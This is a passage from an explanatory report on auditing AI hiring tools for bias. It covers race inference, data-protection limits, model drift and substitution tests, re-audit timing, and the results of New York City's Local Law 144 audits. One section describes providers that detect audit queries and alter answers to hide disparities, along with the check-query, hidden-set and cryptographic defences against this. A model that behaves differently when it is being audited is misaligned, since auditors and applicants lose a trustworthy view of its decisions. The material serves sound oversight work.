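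- probability of a group ∝ group's share of people with the surname × share of the group's members who live in the area

Suppose that 60% of people with an applicant's surname are white and 40% are Black, and that a Black person is five times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's area. Multiplying each share by the relative likelihood gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white and 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 for Black, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 2.0 ÷ (0.6 + 2.0), or 77%.

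If the auditor then treats every such applicant as Black, the errors can hide a disparity. For example, a model might select 50% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants. Suppose 80% of the people the auditor labels Black are Black and the rest are white, while 90% of those labelled white are white and the rest are Black. If the labelling errors are unrelated to who gets selected, the measured selection rates will be 42% for Black applicants and 49% for white applicants. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 7, and the impact ratio rises from 0.80, the four-fifths threshold, to 0.86.

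The errors can also exaggerate a disparity, because they are often related to income and neighbourhood. For example, 60 of 100 Black applicants might live in mostly Black areas and 40 in mostly white ones. The model selects 30% of the 60 and 55% of the 40, or 40% overall. If the method labels only the 60 as Black and counts the other 40 with the 400 white applicants, the measured rates are 30% for Black applicants and about 50% for white applicants, which doubles the gap from 10 points to 20. An auditor can't tell which kind of error dominates without a sample of people whose race is known.

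*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* explains that New York City's hiring law does not allow bias audits to use inferred race or sex, so people who did not state theirs are left out of the calculation. This avoids mislabelling anyone but leaves a smaller and perhaps unrepresentative sample. Disability is hard to infer because names and addresses rarely reveal it.

The law also often restricts asking people about protected characteristics. US employers generally may not ask about disabilities before making a job offer, apart from some voluntary monitoring. Outside mortgage lending, US rules generally bar lenders from asking for a borrower's race or sex, except when lenders test themselves. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits using data on ethnic origin or health unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Sex and age are not in this specially protected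 category, so they are easier to audit. UK law has an exception for using specially protected data to monitor equality of opportunity.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, includes an exception that lets the provider of a high-risk system use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The provider must restrict access to the data, record why it needs the data and delete it afterwards. It may not give other parties access, so the exception helps a company's internal testers far more than an external auditor. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the exception to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk.

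Auditors can recruit volunteers who state their own race or disability and agree to its use in the test, as the UK police test did. They then do not need to infer these traits or get them from the company's records. Recruiting volunteers is one of the few practical ways to find out how a game-based assessment treats people with a particular disability, but a test on the scale described earlier would need hundreds of them for each group.

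## Whether the tested model is the one in use, and stays so

An audit records the answers one auditor received over a few days or weeks. The result may not describe what applicants experience if the auditor received answers that ordinary users would not, if the model changes after the audit, or if the model stays the same but the people it assesses or the way the deployer uses it change.

### Checking the auditor's answers

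A provider that recognises an auditor's queries can answer them differently from everyone else's. Answers can also differ for innocent reasons, such as when an auditor tests a language model through one hosting company and an employer uses the same model through another. *AgentProv* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models produced a different distribution of answers from the original models.

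The simplest safeguard is a set of check queries, whose answers the auditor already knows from ordinary use. Before the audit, the auditor might submit 20 applications through a customer's normal account and record the decisions. The auditor then mixes the same 20 into the audit set and looks for any decision that differs. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, give the probability that this exposes altered answers:

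- probability of detection = 1 − (1 − q × m ÷ n)^k

Here n is the number of queries in the audit, m is the number of answers the provider alters, k is the number of check queries, and q is the probability that the provider can't tell a check query from the others. Suppose the provider alters 40 of 400 answers and can't recognise any of 20 check queries, so q is 1. The answer to each check query then has a 10% chance of being altered. The probability that none of the 20 is altered is 0.9²⁰, or 12%, so the auditor detects the alteration about 88% of the time. If q is 0.5, detection falls to 64%.

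Small alterations are much harder to catch. To reduce a gap in selection rates to the permitted level, a provider must alter at least (gap − permitted gap) × the size of the smaller group answers. With 200 men and 200 women, hiding an excess of 20 points takes 40 altered answers, as in the example. Hiding an excess of one point takes only two, which 20 check queries would detect less than 10% of the time. Detection is also harder when the groups are unequal in size. If the audit set contains only 40 women, eight altered answers can hide an excess of 20 points, and the detection rate is 33%.

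Check queries also assume that an honest provider's model would repeat its answer. A language model may answer the same query differently each time, so the auditor has to repeat each check query and compare how often each answer appears. A mismatch could also mean that the provider updated the model after the auditor recorded the first answers.

Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the audit set among many other cases:

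1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large collection of cases, the candidate set.
2. The provider runs its model on all of them and commits to the answers with a cryptographic digest, so it can't change them later without the auditor noticing.
3. The auditor draws the audit set at random from the candidate set and fetches only those answers. A technique called private information retrieval prevents the provider from learning which ones.
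4. The auditor calculates the gap and compares the check queries with their known answers.

The auditor sees no more answers than in an ordinary audit, so providers should find the method easier to accept. Fetching an answer from a 128-kibibyte database, which can hold a million yes-or-no answers at one bit each, took about a millisecond.

The researchers calculated how often an auditor would catch a provider that hid half of its gap:

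| Data and groups | Check queries | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, hidden audit set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal risk, by race | 20 | 36.5% | 60.1% |
| Criminal risk, by race | 50 | 67.9% | 90.0% |
| Credit card default, by sex | 50 | 20.2% | 36.4% |
| Hate speech, by language | 50 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The hate speech result is poor because the gap was below one point and the smaller group made up only 8% of the cases.

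Hiding the audit set roughly doubled detection because it doubled the share of answers the provider had to alter, not because of the size of the candidate set. A provider that doesn't know which cases the auditor will draw needs a safety margin, and in these calculations that meant removing the whole gap instead of half. A provider willing to accept an even chance of failing would need no margin, and the advantage over an ordinary audit would mostly disappear. The method also can't show that the model serving customers produced the committed answers, so the auditor still needs check queries.

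A zero-knowledge proof addresses that problem more directly. The provider commits to one model and then proves that each answer came from it, without revealing the model. If customers receive proofs tied to the same commitment, they and the auditor know that they are using the same model. However, the proofs are slow to produce. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that needs several minutes to produce a proof for a language model with 13 billion parameters. At five minutes each, 770 audit queries would take about 64 hours. An auditor could wait that long, but customers who expect answers in seconds could not wait minutes for each proof. Secure hardware is faster. It runs the model in a protected part of a chip, which can sign a statement of what software is running, but everyone then has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

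| Method | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|
| Check queries | Answer the audit as usual |
| Hidden audit set | Run the model on the whole candidate set, commit to the answers and operate the retrieval software |
| Cryptographic proofs | Commit to one model and compute a proof for every answer |
| Secure hardware | Run the model on suitable chips and let others check the signed statements |

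Uninvited auditors can use only check queries, because the other methods need the provider's cooperation. A regulator that can set the terms of an audit could already require a hidden audit set at little cost.

### Changes behind the same name

Employers who build on a language model often send requests to a provider's interface and specify the model by name. Some names are aliases, which the provider can redirect to a newer version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under an alias, two months apart. In the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

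Other model names refer to a fixed version. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the parameters behind a model's identifier never change and that an updated model gets a new one. The promise does not cover the systems around the model, such as the safety classifiers that screen requests and the software that selects each word. Anthropic says updates to these occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports drift in Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose identifier is fixed. When the model could choose how much to reason before answering, that amount was the least stable part. A measure of its tendency to favour the first option also shifted over seven weeks.

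Changes can also happen by accident or without the company's approval. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified them, and that at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. That year, the version of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X ran with altered instructions three times. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the changes and a bad update for the other.

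The 2025 study by Chauvin and colleagues gives the best indication of how common unannounced changes are. For more than four months, the researchers made hourly checks of 189 services from ten providers (each service was one model at one provider). They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models. A hosting company can alter or replace its copy of such a model, even though customers might expect open-weight models to be the most stable. The researchers found no changes in the 19 OpenAI services they checked. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

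Some of the 37 may have been false alarms, because the providers had not confirmed them. A later check of 53 inexpensive services found eight lasting changes in 23 days. The host, Together AI, confirmed one of them in a public notice, which said it had redirected requests for a model from the French company Mistral to an entirely different model, twice the size.

A new version needs its own audit even when the provider announces it. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) asked successive models to judge the same 24 research papers. Under one set of instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 95% of them and Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 21%. The gap stayed between 43 and 79 percentage points under every variation of the instructions and software that the study tested. If two versions of a hiring model differed this much, an impact ratio from the lenient version could not be relied on for the strict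 one, because the ratio depends heavily on how many applicants pass.

Newer versions of a model are not reliably better. *The Moving Target* (2026) compared adjacent generations of open models on trustworthiness tests. Scores changed by 8 points on average, compared with about 2 expected by chance, and nearly half of the changes were declines.

### Retired versions

Providers also withdraw old versions. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, stopped accepting requests on 30 November 2026. OpenAI says it gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months' for specialised variants, but may give as little as two weeks' for preview models.

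OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o mini on 14 January 2027. Gao et al. and Keita et al. both used that model in their hiring experiments, and most outsiders will not be able to repeat those parts of their work after that. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models for comparative studies when they are retired. It has committed to preserving its models' parameters and hopes to make old models available again, but has set no date.

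Model retirement is a particular problem for legal claims, which can take years. By the time a rejected applicant's case reaches an expert witness, the model that made the decision may be gone, leaving only whatever answers and records the deployer kept. A version may also remain in use after outsiders lose access to it, because OpenAI sometimes sells developers dedicated capacity to keep running a model past its shutdown date. An employer that runs its own copy of an open-weight model can avoid losing it by storing the model file and the instructions and software used with it.

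### Testing for a change

Providers don't announce every change, so auditors need a way to detect unannounced ones. The basic method is to ask the same questions at two times and test whether the answers come from the same distribution. Asking for long answers makes this expensive, so Chauvin and colleagues examine only the start of each answer in their two studies.

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before writing each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible one, and some interfaces report the logarithms of the highest probabilities. These vary slightly from request to request, partly because servers process requests in batches, so the auditor can't simply check whether they are identical. The 2025 study uses a permutation test:

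1. The auditor sends the single letter "x" ten times and records the log probabilities for the first token of each answer. At a later date, the auditor does the same again.
2. For each token, the auditor averages the ten values from each date and takes the difference. The average size of these differences is the test statistic.
3. The auditor shuffles the 20 records into two random groups of ten, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this many times.
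4. If the real statistic is larger than at least 95% of the shuffled ones, the auditor concludes that something changed.

The method in the 2026 study needs only the text of the answers. When the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, is zero, a model normally picks its most probable token every time. But for a few prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and the model alternates between them. Even a tiny change to the model's parameters breaks the tie, and the model then always gives the same token.

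The auditor finds five such prompts, samples each 50 times for reference, and later sends each one three times. If the model hasn't changed and the two tokens are equally likely, it will give the same token all three times with probability ¼. It will do this on all five prompts with probability (¼)⁵, or about one in a thousand, so such a result is strong evidence of a change.

The table compares these tests with two older approaches. Accuracy is the probability that a test gives a higher score to a slightly altered model than to an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs are for hourly checks at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1.

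| Test | What the interface must provide | Cost per year | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare longer answers | Text | $146 | 0.67 |
| Compare scores on algebra questions | Text | $332 | 0.88 |
| Log probabilities of one token | Log probabilities | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| Tied prompts | Text, at a temperature near zero | $2.20 | 0.90 |

The figure for tied prompts comes from a separate set of altered models, so small differences in accuracy mean little. But the differences in cost are large enough to make it practical to watch hundreds of services at once.

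Both cheap tests depend on the access a service allows. Only 23% of the services that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. They found usable tied prompts on 78% of 131 services. Anthropic has since removed the temperature setting from the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026, so auditors can't set it to zero there. A hiring product that accepts only complete applications won't process the letter "x", so the deployer would have to run the test and share the results.

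An auditor may instead want to know whether an interface serves the model it advertises, including when the provider sends only some requests to a cheaper substitute. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, tests this for models whose parameters are public. The auditor runs a genuine copy and measures how surprising each answer from the interface would be if that copy had written it. Honest providers use different settings, which tend to make all the answers more surprising or all less so. The test therefore adjusts for a common shift before counting the answers that remain very surprising.

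With 200 requests, costing less than $0.16, the test wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When a tenth of the answers came from a substitute model, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it never detected the substitution, even with 400 requests. This may also be the kind of substitution an auditor would most easily overlook.

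*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, 2026) presents a test that compares an interface's answers with those of a trusted one, so it also works for models with secret parameters. The test uses five prompts and 250 requests. Different settings can trigger an alarm even when the model is the right one. This is a false alarm for someone checking whether a provider has cheated, but a discrimination auditor has reason to investigate it, since settings can affect who gets selected.

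Testing a model every hour at the 5% level would produce about 438 false alarms a year even if the model never changed. In their 2025 monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues therefore reported a change only when the statistic rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. A sequential test would be another way to limit false alarms.

None of these tests measures discrimination. They can detect even a single step of further training, which would hardly affect anyone's application, and they can't distinguish a harmless software update from a new model. An alarm is a reason for the auditor to run the discrimination tests again.

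### Updates that preserve the audited gap

Repeating the whole audit after every update would be expensive, so it would help to know in advance which updates leave the result unchanged. Ajarra and Basu (2026) study this question for the demographic parity gap in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*. In their setup, the model's owner gives the auditor a sample of cases with the current model's decisions and describes the class of models it might switch to. For example, the owner might plan to replace a simple formula with a neural network.

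The auditor then looks for models in that class with nearly the same gap as the current model. Ajarra and Basu call these the prospect class. If the current model has a gap of 6 points and the tolerance is half a point, the prospect class contains every candidate with a gap between 5.5 and 6.5 points. (If no candidate matches the current gap exactly, the auditor measures the tolerance from the closest gap among them.) The owner can switch to any model in the prospect class without invalidating the audited figure.

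A replacement model can preserve the gap in selection rates while changing the impact ratio or which group is favored. A model that selects 50% of men and 44% of women has a gap of 6 points and an impact ratio of 0.88. A replacement that selects 30% and 24% has the same gap but a ratio of 0.80. Because the paper ignores the gap's direction, a replacement that selects 44% of men and 50% of women would also count as preserving it. The reversal in Amsterdam's pilot could have passed such a check if the two gaps had been the same size. An auditor using the method should therefore set limits on each group's selection rate as well as on the gap.

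Ajarra and Basu call a class of models weakly auditable if, given enough cases, an auditor can reliably find one model in it whose gap is as close as possible to the current gap. They call the class strongly auditable if the auditor can identify all the models that preserve the gap. Any finite class meets both definitions, but the number of cases needed can be large. For weak auditing, the paper's bound on that number is of the order of 18 ÷ ε² × log(8 × number of models ÷ δ), where ε is the permitted error and δ the permitted probability of failure. With 1,000 possible models and both ε and δ set at 5%, that is about 86,000 cases.

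Whether an infinite class is weakly auditable depends on how flexible its models are. For two men and one woman, a flexible class can produce all eight combinations of decisions, but these give only five different gaps: 100 or 50 points in favour of men, zero, and 50 or 100 points in favour of women. Ajarra and Basu measure complexity with the SP dimension, which counts only the combinations that differ in how they treat the groups. They prove that a class is weakly auditable exactly when its SP dimension is finite.

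If the models in a class are so flexible that they can produce every combination of decisions on arbitrarily large sets of people, the class is not auditable under either definition. As in Yan and Zhang's example of a company that switches models, some models in the class will always match the auditor's sample and treat everyone else differently. Real neural networks have a fixed number of parameters, so this result does not apply to them, but the more flexible they are, the more cases the auditor needs.

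The experiments were small. The owner replaced a logistic regression with a neural network or a random forest, which combines many decision trees. With 1,000 cases, the estimated gap was off by 2.3 points on criminal-risk data and 0.8 points on student data, both above the paper's half-point tolerance. The method also relies on the owner to describe its plans honestly.

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate what could happen if the owner is not honest and has to keep only the answers that the auditor saw. The gap can then grow by at least:

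- (N − B) ÷ size of the larger group

N is the number of people whose decisions would widen the gap if reversed, and B is the size of the audit set. Suppose a certified model selects 250 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women. Selecting the 250 rejected men or rejecting the 250 selected women would widen the gap in favour of men, so N is 500. If B is 400 and the auditor queries only these people, 100 of their decisions remain unchecked, and reversing them would create a gap of 20 percentage points. If the auditor instead draws the 400 at random from all 1,000 people, about 300 of these decisions remain unchecked, and reversing them would create a gap of about 60 points.

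This is a worst case because the company can choose any combination of decisions. When Verma and colleagues limited the company to ordinary models, the gap grew less than the formula predicts. Larger audits reduced the growth further but did not eliminate it. A certificate is therefore much stronger if the company commits to the model itself, as it does with cryptographic proofs, than if it commits only to a list of answers.

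### A fixed model with new applicants

A model can be frozen and correctly identified and still produce a new impact ratio. Suppose that an employer's model passes everyone who scores at least 70. Of applicants with recent experience in the field, 80% reach that score, as do 30% of those without it. These rates are the same for men and women. In the first year, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply. In the second year, the employer also advertises on a website for people returning to work, and many more of the women who apply lack recent experience:

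| | Men, both years | Women, first year | Women, second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| With recent experience | 600 | 500 | 200 |
| Without recent experience | 400 | 500 | 800 |
| Passed | 480 + 120 = 600 | 400 + 150 = 550 | 160 + 240 = 400 |
| Selection rate | 60% | 55% | 40% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.67 |

The impact ratio for women falls from 0.92 to 0.67, below the four-fifths threshold, although the model and the cut-off are the same. A paired test that changed only the applicant's sex would show no effect in either year, and a test for changes to the model would detect none.

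The employer may still be complying with the law despite the lower ratio. The Uniform Guidelines allow for unusual applicant pools after a special recruitment drive, and the employer may be able to show that recent experience matters for the job. But the drop has made that justification important, because if recent experience is irrelevant, the model now rejects many suitable women.

An auditor can anticipate such a shift without querying the model again. If the pass rates for people with and without experience stay at 80% and 30%, and 20% of the women now applying have experience, the new pass rate for women is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40%. The auditor needs to know which characteristics affect the score and how common they are among current applicants in each group. The calculation fails if the applicants differ in some other way that also affects the score.

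### When to audit again

Auditors can repeat an audit on fixed dates, repeat it when something changes, or monitor decisions continuously:

| Approach | What it can miss | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates | Anything that changes and causes harm between audits | A budget for each audit |
| After a change | Changes that nobody announces or detects, and shifts in the applicant pool that nobody tracks | Notices, version records and change tests |
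| Continuous monitoring | Small disparities, and small groups for a long time | Live decisions and applicants' group membership |

Fixed audit dates are easy to enforce but have little to do with when the risk arises. If unannounced changes occurred at random at the rate in the 2025 study, 0.86 a year, a service would have a 58% chance of at least one change in the year after an audit. With annual audits, a change would go unaudited for six months on average. Many of these changes would be too small to matter, so an annual audit could also be unnecessary in some years.

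Auditing after a model changes focuses effort on cases where the old result is in doubt. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends that deployers test an update before they adopt it. The notice period before a model's retirement is a good time to do this, because both versions are still available. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. In those 60 days, an auditor can submit the same applications to the old model and its replacement, so that any difference in the gap comes from the models. After the retirement date, the auditor can make this comparison only with applications for which they have stored the old model's answers.

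Of these approaches, only continuous monitoring of real decisions addresses all three failures, because it measures what happens to applicants whatever the cause. It is slow when there are few applicants. An employer with 100 female and 100 male applicants a month would need about four months to collect the 385 applicants per group required to detect a gap between 50% and 40%. Monitoring also requires information on race or disability that many employers don't have.

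The approaches work best together. A daily change test costs almost nothing where the interface allows it, and a deployer can easily track the mix of applicants. A new audit should follow any new version, new instructions or filters, a different cut-off, an alarm from the change test or a marked shift in the applicant pool. An audit on a fixed annual date catches whatever these triggers missed. Outsiders can tell whether a trigger has occurred only if the audit report states the exact version, instructions, settings and dates. The mandatory audits in New York City often lack even the version number.

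## What the published audits under New York City's hiring law show

Since July 2023, New York City employers that screen applicants with AI have had to get a yearly outside audit of the software and publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes the city as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The published reports show how repeated external auditing works when employers must arrange it and a city department must enforce it.

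### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to give applicants a score, classification or recommendation, and that substantially assists or replaces human judgment. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, narrowed this in its rules to software whose output the employer relies on alone, weighs more than any other factor, or uses to overrule other conclusions. The law generally doesn't cover employers that treat a score as one of several equal factors. It also generally doesn't cover using AI to search a résumé database for people to invite to apply, because those people have not yet applied.

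The auditor cannot have helped build or use the software, be employed by the employer or vendor, or have a financial interest in either. A vendor can arrange an audit for its customers, but the employer is responsible for making sure one is done.

The auditor has to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The city's model report has two, seven and 14 categories respectively, so a complete audit contains 23 ratios. Age and disability are not included. If the software selects people, the auditor compares selection rates. If it scores them, the auditor compares scoring rates:

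- scoring rate of a group = members who score above the median of all applicants in the sample ÷ all members in the sample

Few employers interview everyone above the median. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply, and that 52 of the men and 48 of the women score above it. The published ratio for women is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 14 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.43. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, call the median unrealistic for this reason and want auditors to report disparities along the whole range of scores. The rules also do not specify whether an audit covers the software alone or the whole decision process around it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out.

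The employer must publish the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the number of applicants, rate and ratio for each category. It must also state how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown, and when the employer began using the software. The employer must give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice, with instructions for requesting an alternative process, but it does not have to grant the request.

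The law sets no pass mark. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.5 can publish it and keep using the tool. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, confirms that the law requires no action on any result, though other discrimination laws still apply. This choice has some merit, since a low ratio alone does not prove unlawful discrimination. But the law therefore relies on embarrassment and other regulators to change anything.

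### Whose data goes into an audit

An auditor normally has to use historical data, meaning records of the software's use on real applicants, which several employers can pool. An employer that already uses the software may rely on a pooled audit only if it contributed its own data, while a first-time user may rely entirely on other employers' data. The rules set no minimum contribution and do not require the employers to be hiring for similar jobs. A firm with 200 applicants could therefore publish an audit of 100,000 people that hides a severe disparity among its own 200, as pooling did in the pymetrics data.

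Readers of a published audit often can't tell how much of its data came from the employer that posted it. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted audits of HireVue software with many identical results, which probably came from the same underlying analysis.

If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead. DCWP has not defined that phrase, and its only requirement for test data is an explanation of where the data came from. One audit that Gerchick and colleagues examined used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores. If an auditor draws every group's scores from the same random distribution, the ratios will differ from 1 only by chance, regardless of how the software treats real people. Another audit used test data that gave every group the same selection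 rate. Of the reports, 75% used historical data, 16% used test data, and the rest did not make the source clear.

An auditor may also leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, usually because small groups give unreliable results. But a percentage is a poor measure of reliability. In a pool of 100,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,900 people, nearly five times the 385 needed to detect a gap between selection rates of 50% and 40%. In a sample of 168 people, the size of one of the city's examples, the auditor would have to report a ratio for a group of four.

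Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, want the city to abolish the 2% rule because it excludes some of the people the law is meant to protect. Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, for example, make up about 0.04% of New Yorkers. Without the rule, audits would publish more ratios, but many would be unreliable because the groups are so small. A minimum number of applicants would work better than a minimum share. The present rule does at least require the auditor to publish the excluded group's size and selection rate, so readers can calculate the missing ratio.

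### Why a missing audit proves little

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits, as a job seeker might, with up to 30 minutes for each employer. Most of the employers had hired Cornell University graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. Eighteen employers had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice.

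These numbers can't establish that employers are breaking the law on a large scale. Wright and colleagues list seven possible explanations for a missing audit or notice. The employer may not use such software, may not know about the law, may have decided that the law does not cover its software, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have had an audit and kept the results private, notified applicants by email or post, or published the documents somewhere hard to find. Only some of these break the law. Two employers using identical software could even have different obligations, depending on how much weight each gives to the score. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many are required to.

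They also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two sent audit reports that the students had missed, and one said it used such software elsewhere but not for jobs in New York.

Some employers probably withhold bad results. In a companion study, auditors said that clients had paid for audits of software the law covers and then declined to post them. Employers have a financial incentive to do this, because a published ratio below 0.8 could help start a discrimination case that costs far more than the fines. The fines run up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so a full year costs at most about $547,500. One employer had taken down its report before the students began to search, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 in two categories.

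Selective publication would distort the public record. Suppose 100 employers have audits and 50 of the audits contain a low ratio. If 25 of the employers without a low ratio publish their audits, but only five of those with one do, readers will see 30 audits. Five of those, or 17%, will contain a low ratio, compared with 50% of all 100 audits.

### What 116 audits report

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over more than a year looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. The reports came from 31 organisations and 11 auditing firms. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a published audit, although an industry survey found that more than 98% of them use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so companies without a published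 audit are not necessarily violating it.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. The low ratios all came from comparing groups by race, or by race and sex combined, never by sex alone. Of the sets of results with a low ratio, 41% included a non-white group selected or scored at less than four-fifths of the rate for a white group, and the rest showed no clear pattern.

Wright and colleagues had found only nine ratios below 0.8 out of 386, or 2.3%. Much of the difference arises because they counted individual ratios, while the 53% counts audits with at least one low ratio. If each of the 23 ratios in a complete audit had an independent 2.3% chance of being low, 42% of audits would contain at least one. The ratios in an audit are not independent, but the calculation shows how low ratios can be rare and still appear in many audits. For the same reason, the 53% does not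 mean that half of these tools discriminate. The city's model report includes 17 Native American women, of whom the software selects seven, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

Auditors also disagreed about a calculation that the rules seem to settle. The rules make the most selected group the benchmark, so no ratio should exceed 1. But 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, usually because the auditor had left the most selected group out of the comparison, which inflates the other groups' ratios. If the most selected group has a published ratio of 1.2, another group's published ratio of 0.9 would be 0.9 ÷ 1.2 = 0.75 under the city's definition.

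Some companies still advertised favorable results. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured no biases influenced its screening, but the public version omitted the size of each group and the number of people with missing data. One auditing firm declared that tools had "passed" various standards, in some cases without knowing the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool.

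### What the missing applicants could hide

In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several the people left out far outnumbered those included. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. For each group in turn, they supposed that every applicant with missing data belonged to it, and that the software had rejected all of them or selected all of them:

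- lowest possible selection rate = known members selected ÷ (known members + missing applicants)
- highest possible selection rate = (known members selected + missing applicants) ÷ (known members + missing applicants)

Dividing each by the published rate of the most selected group gives a lowest and a highest impact ratio.

The model report in the city's rules can serve as an example. The software selected 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%) and 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%), a ratio of 0.84. Another 250 people have no recorded race or sex. If all 250 were Black and the software rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 170 ÷ 640 = 26.6%, and the ratio 0.51. If it selected them all, the rate would be 420 ÷ 640 = 65.6%, and the ratio 1.27. The range is narrower for large groups and enormous for small ones:

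| Group | Known applicants | Selected | Published ratio | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 1.17 |
| Asian | 616 | 302 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 1.23 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 1.27 |
| Native American | 41 | 18 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 1.78 |

In this extreme case, 70% of the impact ratios in the published audits that reported the number of people with missing data could fall below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that these people are unlikely all to belong to one group. When they assumed instead that people with missing data were split among the groups in the same proportions as everyone else, 28% of the ratios could still fall below 0.8. In the example, about 38 of the 250 would then be Black. If the software had rejected all 38, the ratio would be 170 ÷ 428 ÷ 0.517 = 0.77.

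Both percentages measure how inconclusive the audits are, and neither estimates how many tools discriminate. Even the 28% allows for a tool that treats people who did not state their race very differently from members of the same group who did. But the method holds the most selected group's rate fixed, so it can understate the possible disparity. If 115 of the 250 were women whom the software rejected and the other 135 were men whom it selected, the ratio for women would be 0.81, compared with 0.89 if the men's rate were held fixed.

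The auditor could easily narrow these ranges by publishing the selection rate of the people with missing data, because the employer knows whom its software selected even if it doesn't know their race. Suppose the software selected 120 of the 250. Then at most 130 rejected people could be added to the Black applicants, and the lowest possible ratio would rise from 0.51 to 170 ÷ 520 ÷ 0.517 = 0.63. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require both this rate and the bounds.

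### Comparing one year with the next

A yearly audit should let outsiders see whether a disparity is growing or shrinking, but only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 that Gerchick and colleagues found were followed by one from 2024. Some of the other 12 employers may have broken the law. Others may have stopped using the software or published a new report that the search missed. A new report may also not have been due if the previous one was from the last weeks of 2023, because the search ended less than a year later.

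When a new report did exist, it sometimes replaced the old one at the same web address. The law allows this because employers have to display only their most recent audit. Gerchick and colleagues had to save permanent copies as they went, and they lost one report that disappeared from its website before they archived it.

Even when an employer had two audit reports, comparing them often revealed little. Nearly all these employers kept the same auditor and the same type of data, which is a good basis for comparison. But some of the new audits seemed to cover the same period as the old ones, in which case they would reveal nothing about the intervening year. Others used newer records, or a mixture of new and old. The reports often lacked a version number or anything else to show whether the vendor had changed the software. In 62% of all the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not identify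 the job, and in 86% they could not find the date of first use, which the law requires.

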